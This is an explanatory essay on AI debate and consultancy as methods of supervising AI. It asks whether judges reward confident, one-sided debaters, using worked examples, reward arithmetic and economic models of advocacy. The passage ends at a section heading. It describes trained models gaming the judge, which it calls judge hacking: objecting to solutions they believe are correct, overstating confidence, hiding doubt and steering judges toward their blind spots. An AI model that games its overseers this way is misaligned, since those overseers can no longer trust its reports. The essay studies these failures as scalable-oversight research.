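# Does AI debate reward confident, one-sided arguers over hedged reasoning?

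## How debate and consultancy work, and what counts as confident or hedged

In AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems, two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge may question it but hears no opponent. It is an open question whether judges in either setup reward a speaker who argues boldly for one thesis over one who weighs many factors and admits how much doubt remains.

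Debate and consultancy both respond to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making language models useful. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad. When they can't, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader who doesn't understand the science can't usefully grade. The hope behind debate is that an opponent as capable as the report's author, with a strong incentive to find faults, will show that reader which parts to check.

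### One debate, step by step

In an invented example, a city lowered its speed limit, and road deaths fell the following year. The question is whether the lower limit was the main cause (answer A) or something else was, such as people driving less (answer B). Deaths began to fall in the month the limit took effect, and they fell most on the streets it covered. But fuel prices rose that year and people drove less, and deaths also fell, though by less, in a neighbouring city that kept its limit. Suppose that the best reading of this evidence gives A a 70% chance of being correct.

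In an assigned protocol, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, so a debater must argue for that answer whatever it would have concluded alone. In an open protocol, the debater chooses. Irving and colleagues described the open kind, in which both debaters pick an answer and may pick the same one. The open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is partly assigned, because one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly and the other must take the opposite side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does not require a rival answer. One model proposes a solution, and a second model, the critic, comments on it and may agree or disagree.

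Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Turns were simultaneous, so each debater saw only what the other had said in earlier rounds. The debater for A opens with the timing and the streets, and the debater for B opens with fuel prices. In the next round, B's debater can bring up the neighbouring city, while A's can object that a general drop in driving doesn't explain why deaths fell furthest on the streets with the new limit. With sequential turns, the later speaker also sees the other's speech from the same round. This could be an advantage, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two arrangements.

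The instructions matter as much as the order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tell their debaters to use logic and persuasive rhetoric, to remember that winning is the primary objective, and never to concede or abandon the assigned statement. A debater assigned to B that privately gives B a 30% chance of being correct can hardly admit it under those rules. Because the rules make the transcript one-sided, it can't show what the model would have said if left to choose.

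After the last round, the judge either picks a winner or assigns probabilities to the answers. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, human judges gave probabilities on every turn, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. They also decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

If the debate is part of training, the verdict becomes a reward. In the 2018 design, the game is zero-sum and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. Other researchers use graded rewards. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, set the reward for a speech to the confidence they expect the judge to have in the speaker's answer at the end of the debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sample eight verdicts from a weaker model. If six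 of the eight favour the system that proposed the answer, that system earns 0.75 and its critic earns 0.25.

In all of these schemes, the truth affects the debater's reward only through the judge. Under the rule that Arnesen and colleagues use, a debater for A who raises the judge's confidence in A from 70% to 95% raises its reward from 0.70 to 0.95, even though the speed limit hasn't changed. Irving and colleagues saw a related problem with all-or-nothing verdicts, which give a losing debater reason to gamble, possibly by misleading the judge. They suggested a graded score, so that a gamble that makes the average result worse also lowers the debater's expected score.

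Researchers can also run debates without using the verdicts to train the debaters. Khan and colleagues and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues do this to test whether the judge does better with debate than without it. To imitate some of the pressure of training, Khan and colleagues generate up to sixteen candidate arguments and keep the one that another model rates most persuasive, but this does not train the debater itself. A debater that is only prompted keeps whatever habits of hedging or boasting it got from earlier training. Training on verdicts shifts those habits toward whatever wins. That can include judge hacking, which means winning approval through the judge's errors instead of through correct answers. A good result without training is therefore weak evidence about what training would do. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system can give users its answer without a debate.

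### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline. For the speed-limit question, a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for A or for B. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks questions, and after some rounds the judge picks an answer. If the consultant is assigned A, the judge will hear about fuel prices only by thinking to ask. The consultant's length limit is twice each debater's, so that the judge has as much to read per round as in a debate.

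The coin toss is meant to model a bad case of RLHF, in which the rater hears from one fluent expert and doesn't know whether to trust it. It also makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, because half of the consultants are assigned to argue for the wrong answer. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes, which Elasky and colleagues prefer because they consider it the cleaner comparison. Arnesen and colleagues add double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for A and a case for B, each written without seeing the other. Comparing this with debate separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of hearing them answer each other.

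### "Harder to lie than to refute a lie"

The 2018 proposal rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob takes the lead by suggesting Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If the claim holds, a debater expects its opponent to expose any falsehood, so its best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

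They support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. The judge is a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and returns yes or no. Alone, it can settle only easy questions, written H(q). If Alice may give it a piece of evidence x, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, written ∃x H(q, x). If Bob may then reply with y, the question becomes whether Alice can say something that wins whatever Bob answers, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange adds another layer to the formula. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

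Irving and colleagues say this is only an analogy, and that their central claim is empirical and may hold in some settings and fail in others. The theory has also needed revision. The original argument assumed that the honest debater could do an exponential amount of computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption with new protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Researchers are still working on arguments too tangled for a judge to evaluate. Most recently, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers worst-case guarantees, while the preceding protocol's guarantees held only on average.

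One feature of the 2018 design that bears directly on boldness is that a debate follows a single line of argument. In their example of choosing between Bali and Alaska, Irving and colleagues don't want the debaters to list every consideration, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. They reason that if two strong opponents chose one path, it is evidence about all the paths they left out. So even perfectly honest debaters would not produce a balanced survey.

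The other is that the central claim concerns lies, and a bold advocate for A may not need any. Every fact in the speech can be true even though it leaves out the fuel prices and the remaining 30% of doubt. An opponent can supply the fuel prices, but the doubt is harder to point to. The proposal partly addresses this. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the judge can require debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before trusting such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

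### Sure, one-sided and overconfident

People who call a debater "confident" may mean that the debater sounds sure, is one-sided, or is overconfident. How sure a debater sounds depends on the words or the percentage they use to state a conclusion. A one-sided debater gives only the considerations that favour their conclusion. An overconfident debater is more certain than the evidence warrants.

Sounding confident, being overconfident and arguing only one side don't always go together. A chemist who is 99.9% sure that water contains hydrogen sounds confident but isn't overconfident. A judge can consider both sides carefully in a court opinion and still be far too certain of the conclusion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates about detective stories. Each opening speech presents true facts that favour its side but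 makes no accusation, so it is one-sided without stating any confidence.

Here are three speeches on the speed limit.

- **Bold:** "The lower limit saved those lives. Deaths fell the month it came in, and they fell furthest on the streets it covered. There is no serious doubt about it."
- **Calibrated:** "The lower limit is the likelier cause, at about 70%. Deaths fell furthest where it applied, and less driving wouldn't explain that. But people did drive less, and the city next door had a smaller fall without changing anything."
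- **Evasive:** "Road deaths have many causes and experts differ. Both explanations have merit, and more research is needed."

The calibrated speech still argues for A and gives the deciding reason. The evasive speech hedges every claim, but it is no more honest than the bold one, since it hides that the evidence leans towards A. Irving and colleagues also anticipated this tactic. They want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can show that the ignorance is justified, because debate would be useless if "we can't know" won every time.

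Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If they are well calibrated, claims they make with 70% confidence prove true 70% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts, and he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. A perfectly calibrated speaker can still be uninformative, for example by answering 50% to every two-way question when the answers are in random order.

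The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. We can treat the bold speech as giving A a 95% probability and the evasive one as giving it 50%, and imagine many similar questions in which A is right 70% of the time.

| Speech | Stated probability of A | Score if A is right | Score if B is right | Average score |
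|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| Calibrated | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Evasive | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The calibrated speaker's average score, in the last column, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the best of the three. The bold speaker's average is worse than that of the speaker who gave even odds. But the bold speaker scores best whenever A is right, which is on seven questions out of ten. A judge who sees one debate and then learns the answer will therefore usually see the bold speaker score best, and can detect the overconfidence only over many questions.

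Tetlock calls a thinker who reasons from one big idea a hedgehog, and one who combines many partial ideas and is wary of big ones a fox. These labels describe how someone arrives at a view, which may differ from how they argue for it. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments think in a scratchpad that the judge never sees, so a model could weigh the fuel prices there like a fox and then argue for A like a hedgehog.

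The judge's confidence is separate from the debaters'. A judge can hear one debater who is sure of A and another who is sure of B and still end up 70% confident in one of the answers. Julian Michael describes a similar aim for debate, in which the debaters bring up the best arguments for each answer and the judge ideally weighs them in a calibrated way.

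## The case that debate rewards confident, one-sided argument

If the debaters only argue and the judge does all the weighing, debate can only be as good as the judge's response to argument. Irving and Askell (2019) discussed this worry in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they described debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow arguments they would never have come up with, and who will drop a bias once somebody points it out, should reach better answers than they would alone, but a judge who likes hearing a bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they didn't know which side people are on.

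They wanted experiments to test whether the winning strategy is honest, which is harder than testing whether honest debaters tend to win. A study that picks its debaters at random could find that the honest ones usually win, even if a practised liar would beat them. Using human volunteers makes this problem worse, because many people are reluctant or clumsy liars and a trained AI system might be neither. Kovařík and Carey (2019) formalise a similar idea mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

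Researchers who train models against a judge share the concern. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, fears that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails because those verdicts don't reliably track correctness. That setup has no opponent. Kenton and colleagues included one in their 2026 experiments and found that debate training reduced judge hacking, in which a model wins the judge's approval without being correct. They still think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

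All of this is about persuasion in general. A model might persuade without being confident or one-sided, for example by using jargon or a proof too long for anyone to check. The claim that debate favours confident, one-sided speakers is narrower and needs a separate argument.

### Why a critic would object to a solution it believes

The argument starts from the rules of the game.

1. The judge has to side with one answer.
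2. The side that the judge picks gets the reward, and the other side gets nothing.
3. Whatever a debater admits makes the judge more likely to pick the other side.
4. A debater therefore earns more by keeping its doubts to itself, however well founded they are.

Suppose one model proposes a solution, and a critic that has checked it is 90% sure it is right. If the critic concedes this, the judge accepts the solution and the critic earns almost nothing. Suppose also that when the critic objects, the judge sides with it 20% of the time if the solution is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. The critic's expected reward for objecting is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is more than it earns by conceding, so it objects.

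The critic's opinion of the solution makes very little difference here to whether it should object. Let *q* be the probability that the solution is right, *m* the rate at which the judge accepts bad objections, and *d* the rate at which it accepts good ones. Objecting earns *qm* + (1 − *q*)*d* on average. Conceding earns about zero, the same as objecting and losing. Even a critic that is certain the solution is right (*q* = 1) earns *m* on average by objecting, so it does better to object than to concede as long as the judge sometimes accepts bad objections.

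Different rewards would change this. Irving and Askell mention letting the judge declare a tie, and they expect ties to be common if telling the truth is the winning strategy, since disagreeing with a true statement would lose. If each side scored 0.5 for a tie, the critic in the example would agree with the solution. With these numbers, it would object only to solutions it thought more likely wrong than right. A penalty of more than about 0.35 for failed objections would also work here.

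Graded rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the critic's reward is the probability the judge finally assigns to the solution being wrong. If the critic honestly reports that it is 90% confident the solution is correct, and the judge believes it, the critic's reward is 0.10. If the critic instead makes a forceful objection that lowers the judge's confidence to 75%, its reward is 0.25.

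### From objecting to overclaiming

So far the argument relies only on the judge being fallible. That explains why the critic objects, but not why the critic would sound confident, since it could instead say that the fourth step has a one in ten chance of failing. A confident objection does better than this hedged one only if the judge gives some weight to how confident the speaker sounds.

In the speed-limit example, answer A (the lower limit) has a 70% chance of being right. A crude imaginary judge asks both debaters how likely A is to be right, averages their numbers, and picks A if the average is above 50% and B if it is below.

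| Debater for A gives A | Debater for B gives A | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | A |
| 70% | 5% | 37.5% | B |
| 95% | 70% | 82.5% | A |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | Coin toss |

When both debaters are honest, the debater for A wins every time. The pressure to exaggerate therefore starts with the debater for B, which has the weaker case and can turn a certain loss into a win by claiming 5%. The debater for A then loses if it honestly claims 70%, and has to claim 95% to draw even. This leaves the judge at 50%, without the information that either debater could have given it.

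A real judge would consider the debaters' reasons as well as their stated confidence, and might learn to ignore the stated confidence once every debater claims to be nearly certain. Claiming near certainty would then no longer help a debater, but an honest 70% wouldn't help either, so the debaters would have no incentive to go back to it.

Word limits also encourage debaters to leave out the other side's evidence. When a speech can have at most 150 words, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, every sentence about fuel prices takes the place of a sentence about the streets where deaths fell furthest. Some conclusions are hard to argue for at any length. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to make a system safe. They worry that people may know some truths only through rules of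 thumb learned from many examples, and that a debater may have no compelling deductive argument for them. A traffic engineer who has watched fifty towns change their speed limits might be right to lean towards A but unable to explain why. Foxes often know things this way, and could lose to a hedgehog with one clean argument. Buhl and colleagues think that some protocols avoid this problem, including one based on cross-examination, but that the protocol in their own sketch does not.

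### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

The critic's example held the judge's error rate fixed at one in five, but a debater in training can raise that rate by learning which arguments the judge gets wrong.

Most of the theoretical worry is about systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, because they favour no particular kind of argument. Errors caused by claims that exploit human biases or emotions don't average out, because a debater can learn to make those claims. Buhl and colleagues suspect that moral and emotional biases matter less in AI research, the domain their sketch covers, but still expect cognitive biases and plain failures of reasoning there.

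Even when a judge's errors are random and average out, they can still discourage a critic from conceding. Such errors give a wrong answer no lasting advantage over a right one, but a critic that concedes settles the case and loses the chance to win through a judge's mistake.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, explains why a low error rate may not protect the judge. Even if people are wrong on only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters may steer the argument towards a strange set of questions that falls mostly within that one in a thousand. The judge could then be wrong nearly every time it matters.

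Irving's partial remedy is to let the opponent overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, a debater could then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge got that many answers wrong. In the comments, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure the fraction when many of the questions have no known answers. Dai also suspects that an opponent could overrule just the few answers that matter to the case, since they are a tiny share of all possible questions. Irving replies that better-resourced teams of experts could sometimes estimate the fraction. Otherwise, developers might raise it until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, an option that Irving admits "isn't amazing".

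Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a related argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a large question into smaller ones, so that the judge has to rule on only a small part of it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and think that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also argue that a judge should be measured on the worst claims an adversary could steer the debate towards, rather than on its average performance.

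A bias toward confident speakers would be an unusual systematic error because it could affect any debate, not just those on a rare set of questions. It would change the verdict only in fairly close debates, though. Irving's remedy is for errors whose location nobody knows, and he hopes that developers can deal with known errors by other means. If people do overrate confidence, developers could at least look for this bias and train judges against it, which would be much harder with a bias that nobody had thought of.

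### What the evidence has to show

The full argument goes through only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Do judges respond to confidence itself, so that the same case wins more often when the speaker sounds surer?
2. Do opponents fail to make overclaiming costly?
3. Does training find the confident strategy?

Evidence that rhetoric sways judges doesn't settle whether confidence does. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested how anchoring, jargon, long-windedness and logical fallacies affect human judges, but none of these is the same as sounding more confident. A clean test would vary the speaker's stated confidence and keep the evidence the same.

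Irving and Askell's own essay contains a small counterexample. They staged a debate about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem. The dishonest debater simply said that such a computer would be fast. The honest one began by saying that there was no proven answer, and gave only "a high probability" that it would be slow. Every judge picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell don't treat this as real data, and the judge could ask questions throughout, but it shows that a debater can open with a hedge and still win.

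Even if an opponent exposes every exaggeration, which was the original hope for debate, the verdict may not change. If the debater for A claims a 95% chance that A is correct and the opponent proves that 70% is fair, A is still the more likely answer, so a sensible judge will still pick it and the debater is not penalized for exaggerating.

An honest opponent may also know that an argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw because the argument is so tangled. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem. An opponent can correct only the misunderstandings it notices. In one of Irving and Askell's earlier informal debates, on a computer science question, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but never realised what the judge was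 thinking.

Arcadia Alignment found some evidence that opponents do help. They had a model write many solutions to each of ten programming problems, and simulated training by favouring the solutions that a weaker judge model scored highest. As they favoured these more strongly, the solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed the effect. However, the problems had checkable answers, and the experiment measured correctness, not how confident the models sounded.

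They also noticed that critics sometimes named several flaws and took them back before finding a real one, by which time the judge had grown suspicious. False objections can evidently reduce a critic's credibility. But these critics had no private scratchpad, so the judge saw every retraction. A critic that stuck to its first objection might have kept more of the judge's trust, in which case the judge was penalizing critics for admitting mistakes as much as for making them.

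A model doesn't need to work out any of this reasoning for itself. If a critic sometimes concedes and sometimes objects, and the objections earn more reward, training makes objections more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same kind of selection in AI-written research: under optimisation pressure, the mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Kenton and colleagues also found that critics had considerable trouble learning to convince a judge of the true solution after the other side had given a flawed one. Pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots seemed much easier to learn.

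Still, a model may never try a strategy that would be rewarded. If it almost always concedes when it agrees, it produces few objections that training could reward, and a short training run might not change the habit. Where honest arguments win more often than bluffs, training should favour honest arguments instead. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to compare how often the same model concedes before and after training, on solutions known to be right.

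## The case that one-sided advocates can still serve the truth

If training does turn debaters into bold advocates who never concede a point, defenders of debate can reply that the debaters only have to find the arguments, and the judge weighs them. The judge can still end up well calibrated even if no debater ever gives an honest probability. Courts divide the work in much the same way, since juries don't expect a defence lawyer to say how likely it is that the client is guilty.

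A debater who hedges may even make it harder for the judge to find the truth. A debater who tries to be balanced has to decide which points to mention and how much weight to give each, and the judge can't easily check those decisions. If each side has its own advocate, both advocates have a reason to raise every point that helps their case, including ones that a balanced summary might drop.

### How boldness can cancel out

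Suppose a judge starts with no opinion, so the odds on answer A are 1 to 1. The debater for A presents evidence that is four times as likely to exist if A is right as if B is right. That moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, which is where a judge who heard only a consultant for A would stop. The debater for B then presents separate evidence that is twice as likely to exist if B is right as if A is right. That halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, which is what all the evidence supports.

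Now suppose that the judge is a little gullible, and that a confident tone multiplies the odds in the speaker's favour by 1.5.

| Debater for A | Debater for B | Odds on A | Judge's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Hedged | 4 to 2 | 67% |
| Bold | Bold | 6 to 3 | 67% |
| Bold | Hedged | 6 to 2 | 75% |
| Hedged | Bold | 4 to 3 | 57% |

When both debaters are bold, the two effects cancel and the judge ends up at 67%, the same as if both had hedged. The judge in the earlier speed-limit example averaged the debaters' stated probabilities, so that judge ended up at 50% when both exaggerated. The judge here does better by weighing the evidence as well as the tone.

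The cancellation protects the verdict, but it doesn't make the debaters more honest. If each debater's reward is the judge's final probability for its answer, each does better by being bold, whatever the other does. For example, the debater for A gets 75% instead of 67% against a hedging opponent, and 67% instead of 57% against a bold one. Training should therefore make both debaters bold, even though neither gets more than if both had hedged. The judge does worst in the last row, where only the debater with the better case hedges.

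If the judge picks the likelier answer, A wins in all four rows, whatever the debaters' tone. Tone would matter in a closer case. If the evidence were 4 to 1 for A and 3 to 1 for B, a bold debater for B would beat a hedging debater for A by 4.5 to 4.

### Evidence that somebody would rather hide

The example assumes that both pieces of evidence reach the judge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies when that happens. In its model, interested parties try to sway a decision-maker with information the decision-maker can verify. They can withhold facts but can't fake them.

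In "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition between advocates may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is shrewd and knows which facts are relevant and what the advocate wants. For example, if products are scored from 1 to 10 on a test, a seller with a 10 will show it. A buyer who understands this will assume that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 will show that too, and so on down the scale. By the same logic, a sceptical judge could get the truth out of a lone consultant by asking for the relevant evidence and assuming the worst if the consultant doesn't produce it.

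Less capable decision-makers can't rely on this, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally help them. It does help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision-maker then needs less shrewdness and prior knowledge. If the judge is leaning the wrong way because a fact is missing, the side that is losing as a result has a strong reason to supply it. In a two-answer debate with a single winner, the two sides' interests are about as opposed as they can be.

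The result depends on the evidence being verifiable. AI debaters can invent facts, so it applies to debate only to the extent that the judge can check their claims or, as the original proposal hoped, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debater who would gain from a fact must also know it. Two copies of one model usually know the same things, which helps, but they also miss the same things. If one debater ran an experiment and the other only read the first's report, the first can leave out an awkward result with little risk. And if both answers are wrong, neither debater gains by pointing that out.

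*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute alone with one who listens to the two parties. Listening to the parties gives strictly better decisions, even when the arbitrator's own investigation is on average as informative as theirs. This is because the arbitrator can decide which party has to prove its case, and so can learn from the parties' silence when neither proves anything.

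In a simplified case, two answers, A and B, are equally likely, each has an advocate looking for proof, and only the right answer can have proof. A's advocate finds proof 90% of the time when A is right, and B's advocate finds it 50% of the time when B is right. If neither finds any, the arbitrator should rule for B, since A's advocate would probably have found proof if A were right. This rule is wrong only when A is right and its advocate found no proof, which is 5% of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds the answer 70% of the time, the average of the two advocates' rates, has to guess in the other 30% of cases and is wrong in half of those, or 15% of all cases.

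The arbitrator has to know which side should have proof, and in this simple version the advantage disappears if both sides are equally likely to have it. Two copies of the same model may be equally capable, but their tasks often differ. If a program has a bug, a capable critic should be able to name an input that makes it fail, whereas the program's defender can't show that every input works. A judge who knows this can put the burden of proof on the critic, so that a confident critic who names no such input loses.

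### Why two advocates may look harder than one neutral investigator

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who will search for it. In their model, a decision-maker can keep the status quo or depart from it in one of two directions. Evidence for only one direction leads to a change, while conflicting evidence, or none, preserves the status quo. The decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searched, and pays the searchers according to the decision.

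This makes it hard to motivate a neutral investigator to examine both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) explains that two conflicting pieces of information cancel out, so the second discovery can undo the first. Suppose each search costs 1 and finds something 40% of the time, and the investigator earns a fee only if there is a change. Searching one side leads to a change 40% of the time. Searching both raises this to only 48%, because nothing changes if both searches succeed. The second search adds just 8 percentage points, so the fee must be at least 12.5 to make it worthwhile. The average payment is then at least 6, for searches that cost 2. This also assumes that the investigator commits to both searches in advance. Otherwise, an investigator who found something for the first side would stop there.

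Suppose there are two advocates, and each earns a fee only if their own side wins. An advocate who doesn't search can't win. One who does search wins when they find something and the other doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. The advocates' bias makes them cheap to motivate, since a fee of about 4.2 is enough to make them search and the average bill is 2, exactly what the searches cost.

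The assumption that pay depends only on the decision fits debate training well, since the reward there also depends on a verdict. It would fit less well if developers could reward a model directly for thorough research. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, also describes a case where advocacy fails. A legislature will adopt policy A or policy B only if two separate pieces of evidence both support it. A neutral researcher who looks into both pieces may find a good reason for change. If the legislature assigns one piece to an advocate for A and the other to an advocate for B, neither investigates, because each would need help from an opponent who has no reason to give it. AI debaters can avoid this problem if both are free to investigate everything, though a tight limit on computing or on the length of speeches could recreate it.

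### When there isn't time to hear everything

Real debates are short, so a judge hears only some of the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out which debate rules waste the least information. In their model, each of five facts supports one of two answers, and the right answer is the one that most of the facts support. Both debaters know all five facts, but the judge has time for only two arguments. Debaters can't lie or raise a fact that helps the other side. There are 32 possible combinations of which answer each fact supports, and a rule is better if the wrong side wins in fewer of them.

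| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins by showing any two facts | 10 |
| One speaker, under the best rule | 4 |
| Two debaters speaking simultaneously, under the best rule | 5 |
| Two debaters speaking in turn, under the best rule | 3 |
| Two debaters speaking in turn, with concessions allowed | 0 |

Under the best rule for a single speaker, facts 1, 2 and 3 form one group, facts 4 and 5 form another, and the speaker must present two good facts from the same group. A speaker with three good facts can always do this. A speaker with only two can do it in four of the ten possible combinations, which are the four mistakes.

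Taking turns improves on this because a debater's choice of reply is informative. Under the best rule, certain replies count as answers to certain arguments, and a debater who gives a different reply in effect admits to lacking the right one. People already seem to reason a bit like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report that the other side's television channel was better on Tuesday. About 69% chose a report about Wednesday over an equally good one about Thursday.

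However, debate can lose this advantage and do worse than a well-designed consultancy if its judging rule is crude. The best rule for taking turns is too intricate to use in ordinary conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a simpler one, in which the second debater has to answer a fact from one group with another fact from the same group. That rule gave seven wrong verdicts, while a single speaker with the same two groups gave only four.

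The last row of the table matters most for hedging. When a debater may concede a fact, there is a rule that never gives the wrong verdict. Suppose the five facts are arranged in a circle and the first debater has facts 1, 2 and 4. This debater concedes fact 5. The rule then requires the opponent to show fact 1, 2 or 4, which is impossible, so the first debater rightly wins. The debater is still an advocate, who concedes in order to win and needs no interest in being balanced, but a rule against ever conceding can throw away information that a well-designed debate would use.

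Another perfect rule also allows false claims. The first debater names three facts as favourable, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them isn't. A bold claim is harmless under this rule because a single refutation decides the debate. Few real questions can be decided that way. In the speed-limit example, showing that people drove less would weaken the case for the new limit but wouldn't settle the question.

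### Judges who don't discount enough

In all of these models, the judge either understands the debaters' motives or follows a rule designed by someone who does. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) looks at what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Both sides already have all the evidence, and each offers the judge an interpretation of it. An interpretation further from the most likely one is less credible but benefits its side more if it wins.

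If the court can tell perfectly which interpretation is more likely, both sides offer the most likely one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more honest rival. If the court makes errors, both sides exaggerate. In one example, the plaintiff wants a high number and the defendant wants a low one. The evidence best supports 0.349, but the plaintiff claims 0.507 and the defendant claims 0.253. The plaintiff wins 43% of the time, so the average ruling is 0.362, which is closer to 0.349 than either side's claim.

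That average is close to the truth, which supports the idea that exaggerations cancel. But it leans towards the plaintiff, who has the weaker case and makes the more extreme claim. And if the court has to choose one of the two claims, no single ruling is nearly as accurate as the average. Froeb and colleagues found that both problems shrink as the court gets better at judging or gets more evidence. The debaters' honesty therefore depends on the judge's skill, which is awkward for debate because it is meant to help judges with questions that are too hard for them.

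In this model, the side with the weaker case also tends to understate how much the evidence proves while arguing for an extreme conclusion. A judge who simply rewarded expressions of doubt would increase the incentive to do this.

Selective evidence can mislead a judge even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose nine of ten studies support A, and each debater has room to describe only one. The judge hears one study for each answer and may conclude that the evidence is evenly split. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a similar trade-off. Its adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties are better informed, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither system is always better. In the ten-study example, the debater for A could mention the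 other eight studies, but the judge would still have to understand why the count matters.

Cancellation also needs evenly matched debaters. In the odds example, if B's debater multiplied B's odds by 3 while A's debater multiplied A's by only 1.5, the judge would end up at 50%. Differences in resources can compound. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, found that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and its rival gathers more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicted. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, concluded that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at lower cost, but that unequal wealth can make an inquisitorial system the better choice.

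Using two copies of the same model removes much of this inequality, but one answer may still be easier to argue for. Limiting what the debaters can argue about may help. Kusterer and Wambach (2019) showed that when one side has more at stake, allowing fewer lines of investigation can lead to more searching overall and a better balance between the sides.

### Advocates who later become advisers

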